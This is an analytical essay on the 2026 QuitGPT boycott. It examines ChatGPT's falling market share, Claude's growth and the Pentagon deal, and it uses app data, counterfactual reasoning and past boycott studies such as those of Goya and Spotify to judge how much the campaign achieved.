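Suppose 100 people use ChatGPT and nobody uses any other chatbot. The next month, 20 of them try Claude as well, and 60 people who had never used a chatbot start with Claude. Claude now has 80 users and ChatGPT still has 100. ChatGPT's share of the two user counts combined has fallen from 100% to 56% (100 out of 180), though nobody has stopped using it.

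Something similar happened in 2025. The number of people using chatbot apps each day rose 152% in the year to January 2026, according to Apptopia. ChatGPT's share fell from 69.1% to 45.3%, but the market became 2.52 times as large, so ChatGPT's daily users rose by about 65% (45.3 × 2.52 / 69.1 ≈ 1.65).

ChatGPT lost daily users in March 2026, but far fewer than Claude gained. If we count all daily users in the US app market in February as 100, ChatGPT had 42 and Claude had about 4. The market grew 5% in March, to 105. ChatGPT fell by 1.4 to 40.6 (38.7% of 105), while Claude rose by about 6.5 to 10.5. Even if every user ChatGPT lost had gone to Claude, they would account for only about a fifth of Claude's increase.

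The website figures support the same conclusion. Between February and April, Claude gained about 17 million visits a day worldwide, while ChatGPT lost about 8 million, less than half as many.

These are net changes, so they limit how much ChatGPT shrank but not how many people switched.

Data on people who use several chatbots give a little evidence of whether rivals gained users. According to Moore and Moore, for most of 2025 fewer than 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users visited another large provider, and 9% of consumers that year paid for more than one of the four services studied. Apptopia estimated that about 20% of AI app users were using at least two by January 2026.

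Apptopia concluded in June that Claude was "not stealing consumers on mobile from ChatGPT", citing the growing overlap between their audiences. The share of Claude users who also used ChatGPT rose from 58.3% in January to 65.8% in May, and the share of ChatGPT users who also used Claude rose from 1.4% to 3.7%.

Those percentages are good evidence that most people added Claude without giving up ChatGPT. But they don't establish that few people switched, because Claude's audience had grown so much. For every 100 people using Claude in January, about 42 did not use ChatGPT. If the audience was twelve times as large in May, there were then 1,200 people using Claude, of whom about 410 did not use ChatGPT. Some of the additional 368 had presumably left ChatGPT, while others had never used it or used it only on the web, but Apptopia's figures don't separate these groups.

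The overlap figures also conflict with Apptopia's market shares. If 37 of every 1,000 ChatGPT users also use Claude, and those 37 are 65.8% of Claude's users, then Claude has about 56 users for every 1,000 of ChatGPT's. But a 17% share of daily users in May would give it more than 400 for every 1,000. Apptopia may have counted monthly users for the overlap and daily users for the shares, but that would explain the gap only if Claude's users opened the app far more regularly than ChatGPT's. Similarweb found instead that ChatGPT's monthly app users were the most likely to return on a given day. Claude's growth is too large and appears in too many datasets to be an error, but its 17% share may well be too high.

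### ChatGPT's fall below 50%

In its June press release, Sensor Tower announced that ChatGPT's market share had fallen below 50% for the first time in March. The figure is a share of the people who use AI assistants by app or web, not of subscribers, revenue or time spent. Sensor Tower gave no country for this figure in the release, but it did specify the United States when reporting that Claude's share had more than tripled.

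By May, Gemini had 27.7% on this measure and Claude 10.3%, according to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground*. The article also cited Sensor Tower's finding that people were becoming more willing to switch between assistants.

March makes the milestone look like a result of the boycott or the Pentagon deal, but the date depends on what is counted. In Apptopia's comparison of American apps, ChatGPT was already below 50% in January. On Similarweb's count of web visits, it never fell below half at all, with a low of 53.7% in May. Estimates from 2026 range from under 40% to over 80%:

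| What the share measures | Month | ChatGPT's share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily US users of the seven largest apps | March | 38.7% | Apptopia |
| People using AI assistants by app or web | March | below 50% | Sensor Tower |
| Worldwide web visits to seven chatbots | October | 56.6% | Momentic |
| Web visits and app sessions for six chatbots | September | over 81% | EconoTimes |

The last of these is high partly because ChatGPT's app users open it often. Someone who opens ChatGPT ten times a day and Claude once counts as one user of each, but ten of the eleven sessions are ChatGPT's. No rival reached 10% of sessions, according to EconoTimes. A boycotter who moves half their questions to a rival but still opens ChatGPT every day still counts as a ChatGPT user in the first two rows, and only the counts of visits and sessions can show that they are using it less.

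A chatbot's share can also fall when its use barely does. Between October 2025 and October 2026, ChatGPT's share of web visits fell by 16.5 points, but its visits fell by only 2%. Total visits to the seven chatbots grew by 27%, and nearly all the growth went to Gemini and Claude.

### Whether the March newcomers stayed

Claude still had far more daily US app users after the publicity faded than it had in January. The number was roughly seven times January's level in March and twelve times in May, and it peaked in June. In August it was 12.4% below the peak but still more than ten times January's level. Apptopia's Adam Blacker, who had suggested in November 2025 that Claude might have lost its chance to become a mass consumer product, called the rise a "magical run" that had ended for the time being.

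The main chatbot apps as a group, not just Claude, lost daily users that summer. But Claude's downloads fell especially far, to 3.2 million in August, 57% below the March high. With fewer new users, Claude depended more on keeping its existing users.

High totals don't prove that the people who came in March were still there, because later arrivals could have replaced them. Apptopia put Claude's churn, the share of users (paying or not) who stop using the app, at 36% in February, down from 55% the previous August. If 36% is a monthly rate and applied equally to everyone, about 11% of March's newcomers would have stayed without a break until August (0.64^5 ≈ 0.11). But churn varied between users. Among the heaviest users it was 12% in March, and at that rate about 53% would have remained.

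The Next Web reported in June that, according to Sensor Tower, ChatGPT was still better than Claude at keeping new sign-ups, but the gap was closing. That is encouraging for Claude, given how many people had downloaded it on impulse that spring. People who joined out of anger at OpenAI may have lost interest sooner than other new users, or been more determined to stay. Finding out would require tracking the people who installed Claude between 28 February and the end of March, and none of these firms has published that data.

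Claude's web traffic suggests that the gains lasted, though web visitors may not be the same people who downloaded the app. Visits levelled off between 947 million and 1.01 billion a month from May to September, then rose 24% to 1.25 billion in October, more than twice March's total. Momentic notes that Anthropic had released three new models in the preceding weeks. ChatGPT's visits also rose in October, by 127 million, so Claude's October increase did not come from a fall in ChatGPT's traffic.

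Gemini's worldwide web visits in October were 9% below their May peak, although still about twice Claude's. In the United States that month, Claude had nearly as many visits as Gemini, 287 million to 320 million. ChatGPT had 1.22 billion, twice as many as the two combined.

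## How much of the change can be credited to QuitGPT

The Pentagon deal probably caused most of the jump in uninstalls at the end of February. QuitGPT probably added somewhat to it, but the published data can't show by how much. ChatGPT began losing market share well before the campaign, and studies of similar boycotts have found little lasting effect on sales. The campaign got part of what it wanted on political donations when OpenAI's president did not go ahead with a second $25 million gift, though pressure from his own staff seems to have mattered more than cancelled subscriptions.

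### What would have happened anyway

The campaign's effect is the difference between what happened and the **counterfactual**, which is what would have happened if QuitGPT had never existed and everything else had stayed the same. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so researchers estimate it, for example from the earlier trend or from a similar company that nobody boycotted.

The estimated effect depends heavily on what would have happened without the campaign and the Pentagon deal. According to Apptopia, ChatGPT's share of daily US app users fell by 3.9 percentage points between February and April. If the share would otherwise have held steady, the campaign and the deal together could account for the whole drop. But if its earlier trend had continued, the share would have fallen by about five points, so ChatGPT did slightly better than that trend predicted.

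Causes can also overlap. Suppose 100 people quit ChatGPT in one weekend. Sixty would have quit over the Pentagon deal even without QuitGPT. Ten quit because of QuitGPT's campaign over Greg Brockman's donation and would have done so without the deal. The other thirty were angry about the deal but left only because they learned how from a QuitGPT post. Without the campaign, 40 fewer people would have quit, and without the deal, 90 fewer. Those numbers add up to 130 because the thirty who needed both are counted twice. So even with perfect data, there may be no single answer to what percentage of the departures QuitGPT caused.

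### The sharp break came after the deal

One way to test whether an event caused people to leave ChatGPT is to check whether departures rose just after it. This works best with daily figures and when no other likely cause occurred around the same time.

QuitGPT's count passed 700,000, and then 1.2 million, before OpenAI announced its deal on 27 February. The published figures show no sharp rise in ChatGPT uninstalls during those weeks, but US uninstalls nearly quadrupled the day after the announcement.

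How much this counts against the 700,000 claim depends on how many people delete ChatGPT on a normal day, which isn't public. If 700,000 Americans had deleted the app over two weeks, uninstalls would have risen by 50,000 a day. That would have doubled a normal level of 50,000 a day, or raised one of 250,000 by a fifth. The 17,000 people who signed pledges would have added only about 1,200 a day, an increase of between 0.5% and 2.4%, which is too small to notice. Sensor Tower's average for February could also hide a fairly large temporary increase.

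The test is also somewhat biased against finding an effect from QuitGPT. The threefold increase after the deal was measured against the previous 30 days, most of which came after the campaign's launch, so the baseline included any uninstalls the campaign had already caused. And someone who saw a QuitGPT post on 10 February but didn't delete the app until the 28th would appear to have responded only to the deal.

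Other news was breaking even in mid-February. Ekpotu dates the first leaks about the Pentagon's anger at Anthropic to 13 February, the same day Futurism reported the 700,000 figure. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline.

After the deal, timing can't separate its effect from the campaign's, because QuitGPT was by then spreading news of the deal. The operator of QuitGPT's Instagram account told Axios that the account gained about 10,000 followers. FOX 13 reported that demonstrators tied to the group gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters on 3 March. A person who deleted ChatGPT that week could easily have learned about the contract from a QuitGPT post.

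To measure the campaign's effect, researchers would need to compare people who saw its posts with similar people who didn't. Comparing QuitGPT's followers with everyone else wouldn't be enough, because people who follow a boycott account are more likely to leave ChatGPT anyway.

### Other reasons to leave ChatGPT or try Claude

The other possible causes had different dates and should have left different patterns:

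| Possible cause | When it began | What it should have produced | What the figures show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition from other chatbots | 2025 or earlier | A gradual loss of share | A loss of share at a similar pace before and after the deal |
| QuitGPT's donations campaign | Early February | More US uninstalls by mid-February | No clear break, in coarse data |
| Anthropic's Super Bowl adverts | 8 February | More interest in Claude within days | Claude climbed the App Store chart during February |
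| Adverts in ChatGPT | February | Departures among users who saw adverts | No separate figures for those users |
| The retirement of GPT-4o | Early 2026 | Departures in many countries | A backlash concentrated in the United States |
| Anthropic's refusal | 26 February | More Claude downloads before OpenAI's deal | A 37% rise on 27 February |
| The Pentagon deal | 27–28 February | A sudden rise in uninstalls | US uninstalls nearly quadrupled on 28 February |

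Claude's early growth probably owed more to Anthropic's adverts and new products than to QuitGPT. The campaign's site listed both Gemini and Claude as "alternate corporate options". If its followers had driven Claude's growth in February, Gemini should have gained some of them too. But Gemini's share of daily US app users stayed at about 25% while Claude's more than doubled.

Sympathy for Anthropic's refusal also seems to have helped Claude before most people could have heard about OpenAI's deal. Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract on Friday 27 February, and OpenAI announced its own deal hours later. Claude's US downloads rose 37% that day, but ChatGPT's also rose 14%, so some of Claude's increase may have had nothing to do with the dispute. Claude's downloads rose 20% relative to ChatGPT's on Friday (1.37 / 1.14) and 74% on Saturday (1.51 / 0.87).

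The much larger change on Saturday fits anger at OpenAI, but it could also reflect more people hearing about Anthropic's refusal. The uninstalls are a clearer sign of anger, because people who downloaded Claude only out of admiration for Anthropic had little reason to delete ChatGPT.

The effect of adverts in ChatGPT is harder to separate from that of the campaign, because Rutger Bregman used them in his appeal for the boycott. In The Algorithmic Bridge, Alberto Romero listed dissatisfaction with the product, including adverts, among the reasons ChatGPT was already losing ground. Adverts could drive some free users away while persuading others to pay for a plan without them, so they might have increased subscriptions.

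### Comparing ChatGPT with something else

Researchers usually estimate the effect of a political controversy by comparing the company with another that wasn't involved. *Corporate Political Positioning and Sales* (2023) used this method for a brand whose political stance had become public. The brand's sales then grew by 17.1% relative to a control brand's. Sales grew more where local voters shared the brand's politics, and could fall where voters didn't.

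*Consuming Values* used card transactions and a more elaborate method called synthetic difference-in-differences. The method weights several comparison companies, rather than relying on one, so that their combined sales track the affected company's sales before the controversy. Their later sales are then used to estimate what the affected company's sales would have been without it.

Comparing ChatGPT with Gemini would overstate QuitGPT's effect if people who quit ChatGPT switched to Gemini. Suppose each has 1,000 users, and 60 people leave ChatGPT, 40 of them for Gemini. ChatGPT loses 6% of its users and Gemini gains 4%, a difference of ten percentage points, although ChatGPT's actual loss was six. An unrelated subscription, such as a music service, would avoid this problem but might not follow the same trends as a chatbot.

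Comparing the United States with other countries would help to rule out causes that affected users everywhere, such as the loss of GPT-4o. But the American dispute had some effect in other countries too. Romero relayed a TechCrunch report that Claude was also the most popular free iPhone app in six other countries, including Canada and Germany. Bregman was also promoting the boycott in the Netherlands, and VU Amsterdam linked the boycott's growth to OpenAI's work with the American government.

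Comparing Democratic and Republican areas would be more useful. If people left because of politics, departures should have been higher in Democratic areas, whereas a dislike of adverts should have affected both more evenly. This would need local data, but the Sensor Tower and Apptopia figures quoted in coverage of the boycott are national. Even local data wouldn't separate QuitGPT's effect from the Pentagon deal's, because Democrats were probably more likely to object to both Brockman's donation to Trump and the administration's treatment of Anthropic.

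### Asking the people who left

A survey could ask former users why they left. It would need a representative sample, including people who never posted about leaving. It should ask when they first heard of QuitGPT and whether they had already decided to leave by then. It should also let them give several reasons, since someone may have been angry about both the donation and the deal.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed users about why they chose particular chatbots. ChatGPT's users rated its interface and its fit with their work as more important than the quality of its answers. This suggests many people would need a strong reason to leave a familiar product, but it doesn't show why people left.

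Accounts from people who left are mostly anecdotes. BGR's *Why Are People Getting Rid Of ChatGPT* described forum users who had switched to Claude, some of whom thought they might come back, and others who had become wary of all chatbots. People who write about leaving are probably more political than those who simply stop paying.

Even a sincere answer about why someone cancelled can be hard to interpret. One MediaPost commentator supported QuitGPT and cancelled ChatGPT, but did so after the Pentagon dispute and was already using Claude for free. The campaign, the Pentagon deal and familiarity with a rival may all have been necessary.

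### What happened to Goya and Spotify

Researchers have used purchase data to measure the effect of similar boycotts. In July 2020, Robert Unanue, chief executive of the large Latin food brand Goya, praised President Trump at the White House. Critics called for a boycott, and Trump's supporters responded with a "buycott", urging people to buy more.

Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu estimated the combined effect in *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (2022). They used purchase records for 33,486 households that had bought Goya products in 2019 or 2020, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* (2023). They matched these households to county election results and adjusted for seasons, prices, holidays and the pandemic's effect on food sales.

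Goya's sales rose by 22%, but the increase disappeared within three weeks. In heavily Republican counties, they rose by 56.4%. The researchers found no strong boycott effect in heavily Democratic counties or among Latino customers. News readers would probably have expected the opposite, since more than 1,500 stories had Goya in the headline and only 18 mentioned the buycott.

The Goya boycott was weak partly because only 7% of American households regularly bought Goya, whereas anyone could join the buycott. ChatGPT has a similar imbalance, since most of its users don't pay and so had no subscription to cancel.

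But ChatGPT is easier to replace than some of Goya's products. Food Dive reported that sales of Goya items such as canned beans fell in Democratic counties, while sales of its adobo seasoning, which has fewer substitutes, held up better. If Bregman was right that switching chatbots takes ten seconds, a boycott might affect ChatGPT more than it affected Goya as a whole.

The Goya study also had trouble separating causes. In a published comment on it, the marketing researchers Bronnenberg and Dubé (2023) pointed out that Unanue had announced a large food donation at the same event, which could have won over some customers. Trump and his daughter Ivanka then posed with Goya products, which may have worked as advertising. A military contract and a rival's sudden fame are much bigger problems for measuring QuitGPT's effect.

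Spotify is a closer comparison because it sells subscriptions. In January 2022, the musician Neil Young demanded that it remove his songs because of COVID-19 misinformation on Joe Rogan's podcast, and calls for a boycott followed. Liaukonytė and her co-authors examined the results in *Spilling More Beans on Political Consumerism*, using card data from 1.56 million Americans. They subtracted Spotify's earlier growth trend, adjusted for the time of year, and looked for a drop in the next eight weeks. They found no detectable effect on paying subscribers or revenue. (They couldn't observe free users, who might have left or listened less.)

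Spotify's playlists make it harder to leave than ChatGPT, and ChatGPT's controversy, unlike Spotify's, was followed a few weeks later by a second, more famous one. I therefore expect a larger effect on ChatGPT, though the Spotify result is a good reason not to treat online anger as evidence of cancellations.

The same method could work for ChatGPT, since firms such as Indagari track card payments. But ChatGPT's record sign-ups in early 2026 and the growth of its cheaper Go plan would make its earlier trend a poor baseline for comparison. The result would also combine the effects of the campaign and the Pentagon deal.

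Both the Goya and Spotify boycotts faded from Twitter within two weeks. *Spilling More Beans* also cited research finding that chief executives' statements about gun control stopped affecting consumers within eight to ten weeks. ChatGPT's uninstalls seem to have followed a similar course, staying high in March and easing in April.

### How much credit the campaign deserves

The best argument for crediting QuitGPT is that the campaign was in place before the deal made people angry. Its site already explained how to leave ChatGPT, named other chatbots and connected OpenAI's leadership to Trump, and the campaign had reached a large audience through Mark Ruffalo. After the deal, Axios found people on social media giving Brockman's $25 million donation as one reason for leaving, which suggests that the campaign's original complaint had become part of the wider backlash. Someone who was only annoyed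 by the deal may have deleted the app because QuitGPT had made it seem easy and worthwhile.

But people may not have needed QuitGPT to think of deleting ChatGPT. A Reddit post about the deal that said "Cancel and Delete ChatGPT!!!" received 30,000 upvotes. The dispute had also put Claude in the news, so anyone following it already knew of an alternative. People could also have learned about Brockman's donation from press coverage that began in January.

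A MediaPost writer supported the boycott's aims but made a broader case against it. The writer considered QuitGPT a real protest, but thought a $20 cancellation meant little to a company with $13.1 billion in annual revenue. The writer also argued that most AI users didn't understand what they were buying and had no alternative to switch to.

Claude's growth in March makes the last point less convincing, since many people found another chatbot quickly. ChatGPT's continued growth is better evidence for the sceptics. ChatGPT might have grown faster without QuitGPT, but the campaign didn't stop people from joining or paying.

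I think QuitGPT helped get some people who were angry about the deal to leave, but that most of the late-February surge would have happened without it. The campaign had been running for nearly a month, and the clear change came only when OpenAI gave people a new reason to leave.

### What Sam Altman conceded

A boycott can succeed without reducing sales. Brayden King, an expert on corporate social responsibility cited by Bronnenberg and Dubé, considers media attention the best predictor of whether a boycott works. Goya's board voted to censure Unanue less than six months after his remarks, even though the company's sales hadn't suffered.

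OpenAI responded to the Pentagon backlash within days. Altman admitted the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and he wrote in a post quoted by Ekpotu, "We shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday". He announced plans to amend the contract to say the government would not use OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of US citizens, and he urged the government to reverse its decision against Anthropic.

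The planned amendment addressed one of QuitGPT's objections to the deal but left the deal in place. Altman had already said that the deal prohibited domestic mass surveillance, so the change may have been more a clarification than a new restriction. QuitGPT can claim some credit as one of the loudest critics, but Anthropic had made surveillance a central issue before OpenAI signed the deal.

The speed of OpenAI's response suggests that bad publicity mattered more than lost revenue. The company could presumably see cancellations rising, but it would have lost little money in a few days.

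### Whether the donations stopped

When the press reported a partial retreat at the end of September, OpenAI's executives had not publicly committed to ending the donations QuitGPT objected to.

Leading the Future, the industry super PAC, had said that Brockman and his wife Anna would give it $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that the PAC told the New York Times in February that the second payment would arrive in the first quarter. The money didn't arrive in that quarter or the next. In June, Brockman told OpenAI staff on Slack that the couple had "no plans to donate more at this time".

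Brockman cited the effect on OpenAI's employees, saying he felt terrible that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here" (quoted in Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). Other reporting supports this explanation. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that employees pressed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global affairs chief, about the super PAC at a tense meeting in May. Lovely (2026) drew on internal Slack messages and credited the staff in the headline, *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*.

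After OpenAI distanced itself from Leading the Future on 1 June, one employee welcomed having a statement to show congressional staff. That suggests at least some of the internal concern was about OpenAI's reputation in Washington rather than subscribers.

Some of the other pressure came too late to explain Brockman's June message. In July, OpenAI employees announced that they would give more than $200,000 to a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance. In September, about 100 Democratic campaign staffers called on their party to reject Leading the Future's money. At most, these could have discouraged Brockman from changing his mind again.

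QuitGPT could have contributed, since it began criticising Brockman's donations in February, before the second payment was due. The payment did not arrive on time. That timing is suggestive, but the payment may be late rather than cancelled, and Brockman might have delayed it for other reasons. The Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from both inside and outside OpenAI. QuitGPT may have helped indirectly by making the donations a public embarrassment that employees had to answer for.

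Even so, Brockman gave the campaign much less than it had asked for. He privately told staff about his current plans for one super PAC but did not promise never to donate again. In its June statement, OpenAI discussed Leading the Future but not MAGA Inc., the pro-Trump group to which the Brockmans had given the $25 million that started the boycott.

The super PAC Leading the Future kept the first $25 million. In October, *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*, an article on the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網, relayed a Reuters report that the group was trying to influence at least 48 congressional races. By then, QuitGPT's organisers had started a new campaign, *Bleeding the Future*, which brought together more than 50 organisations to ask candidates to refuse the super PAC's support.
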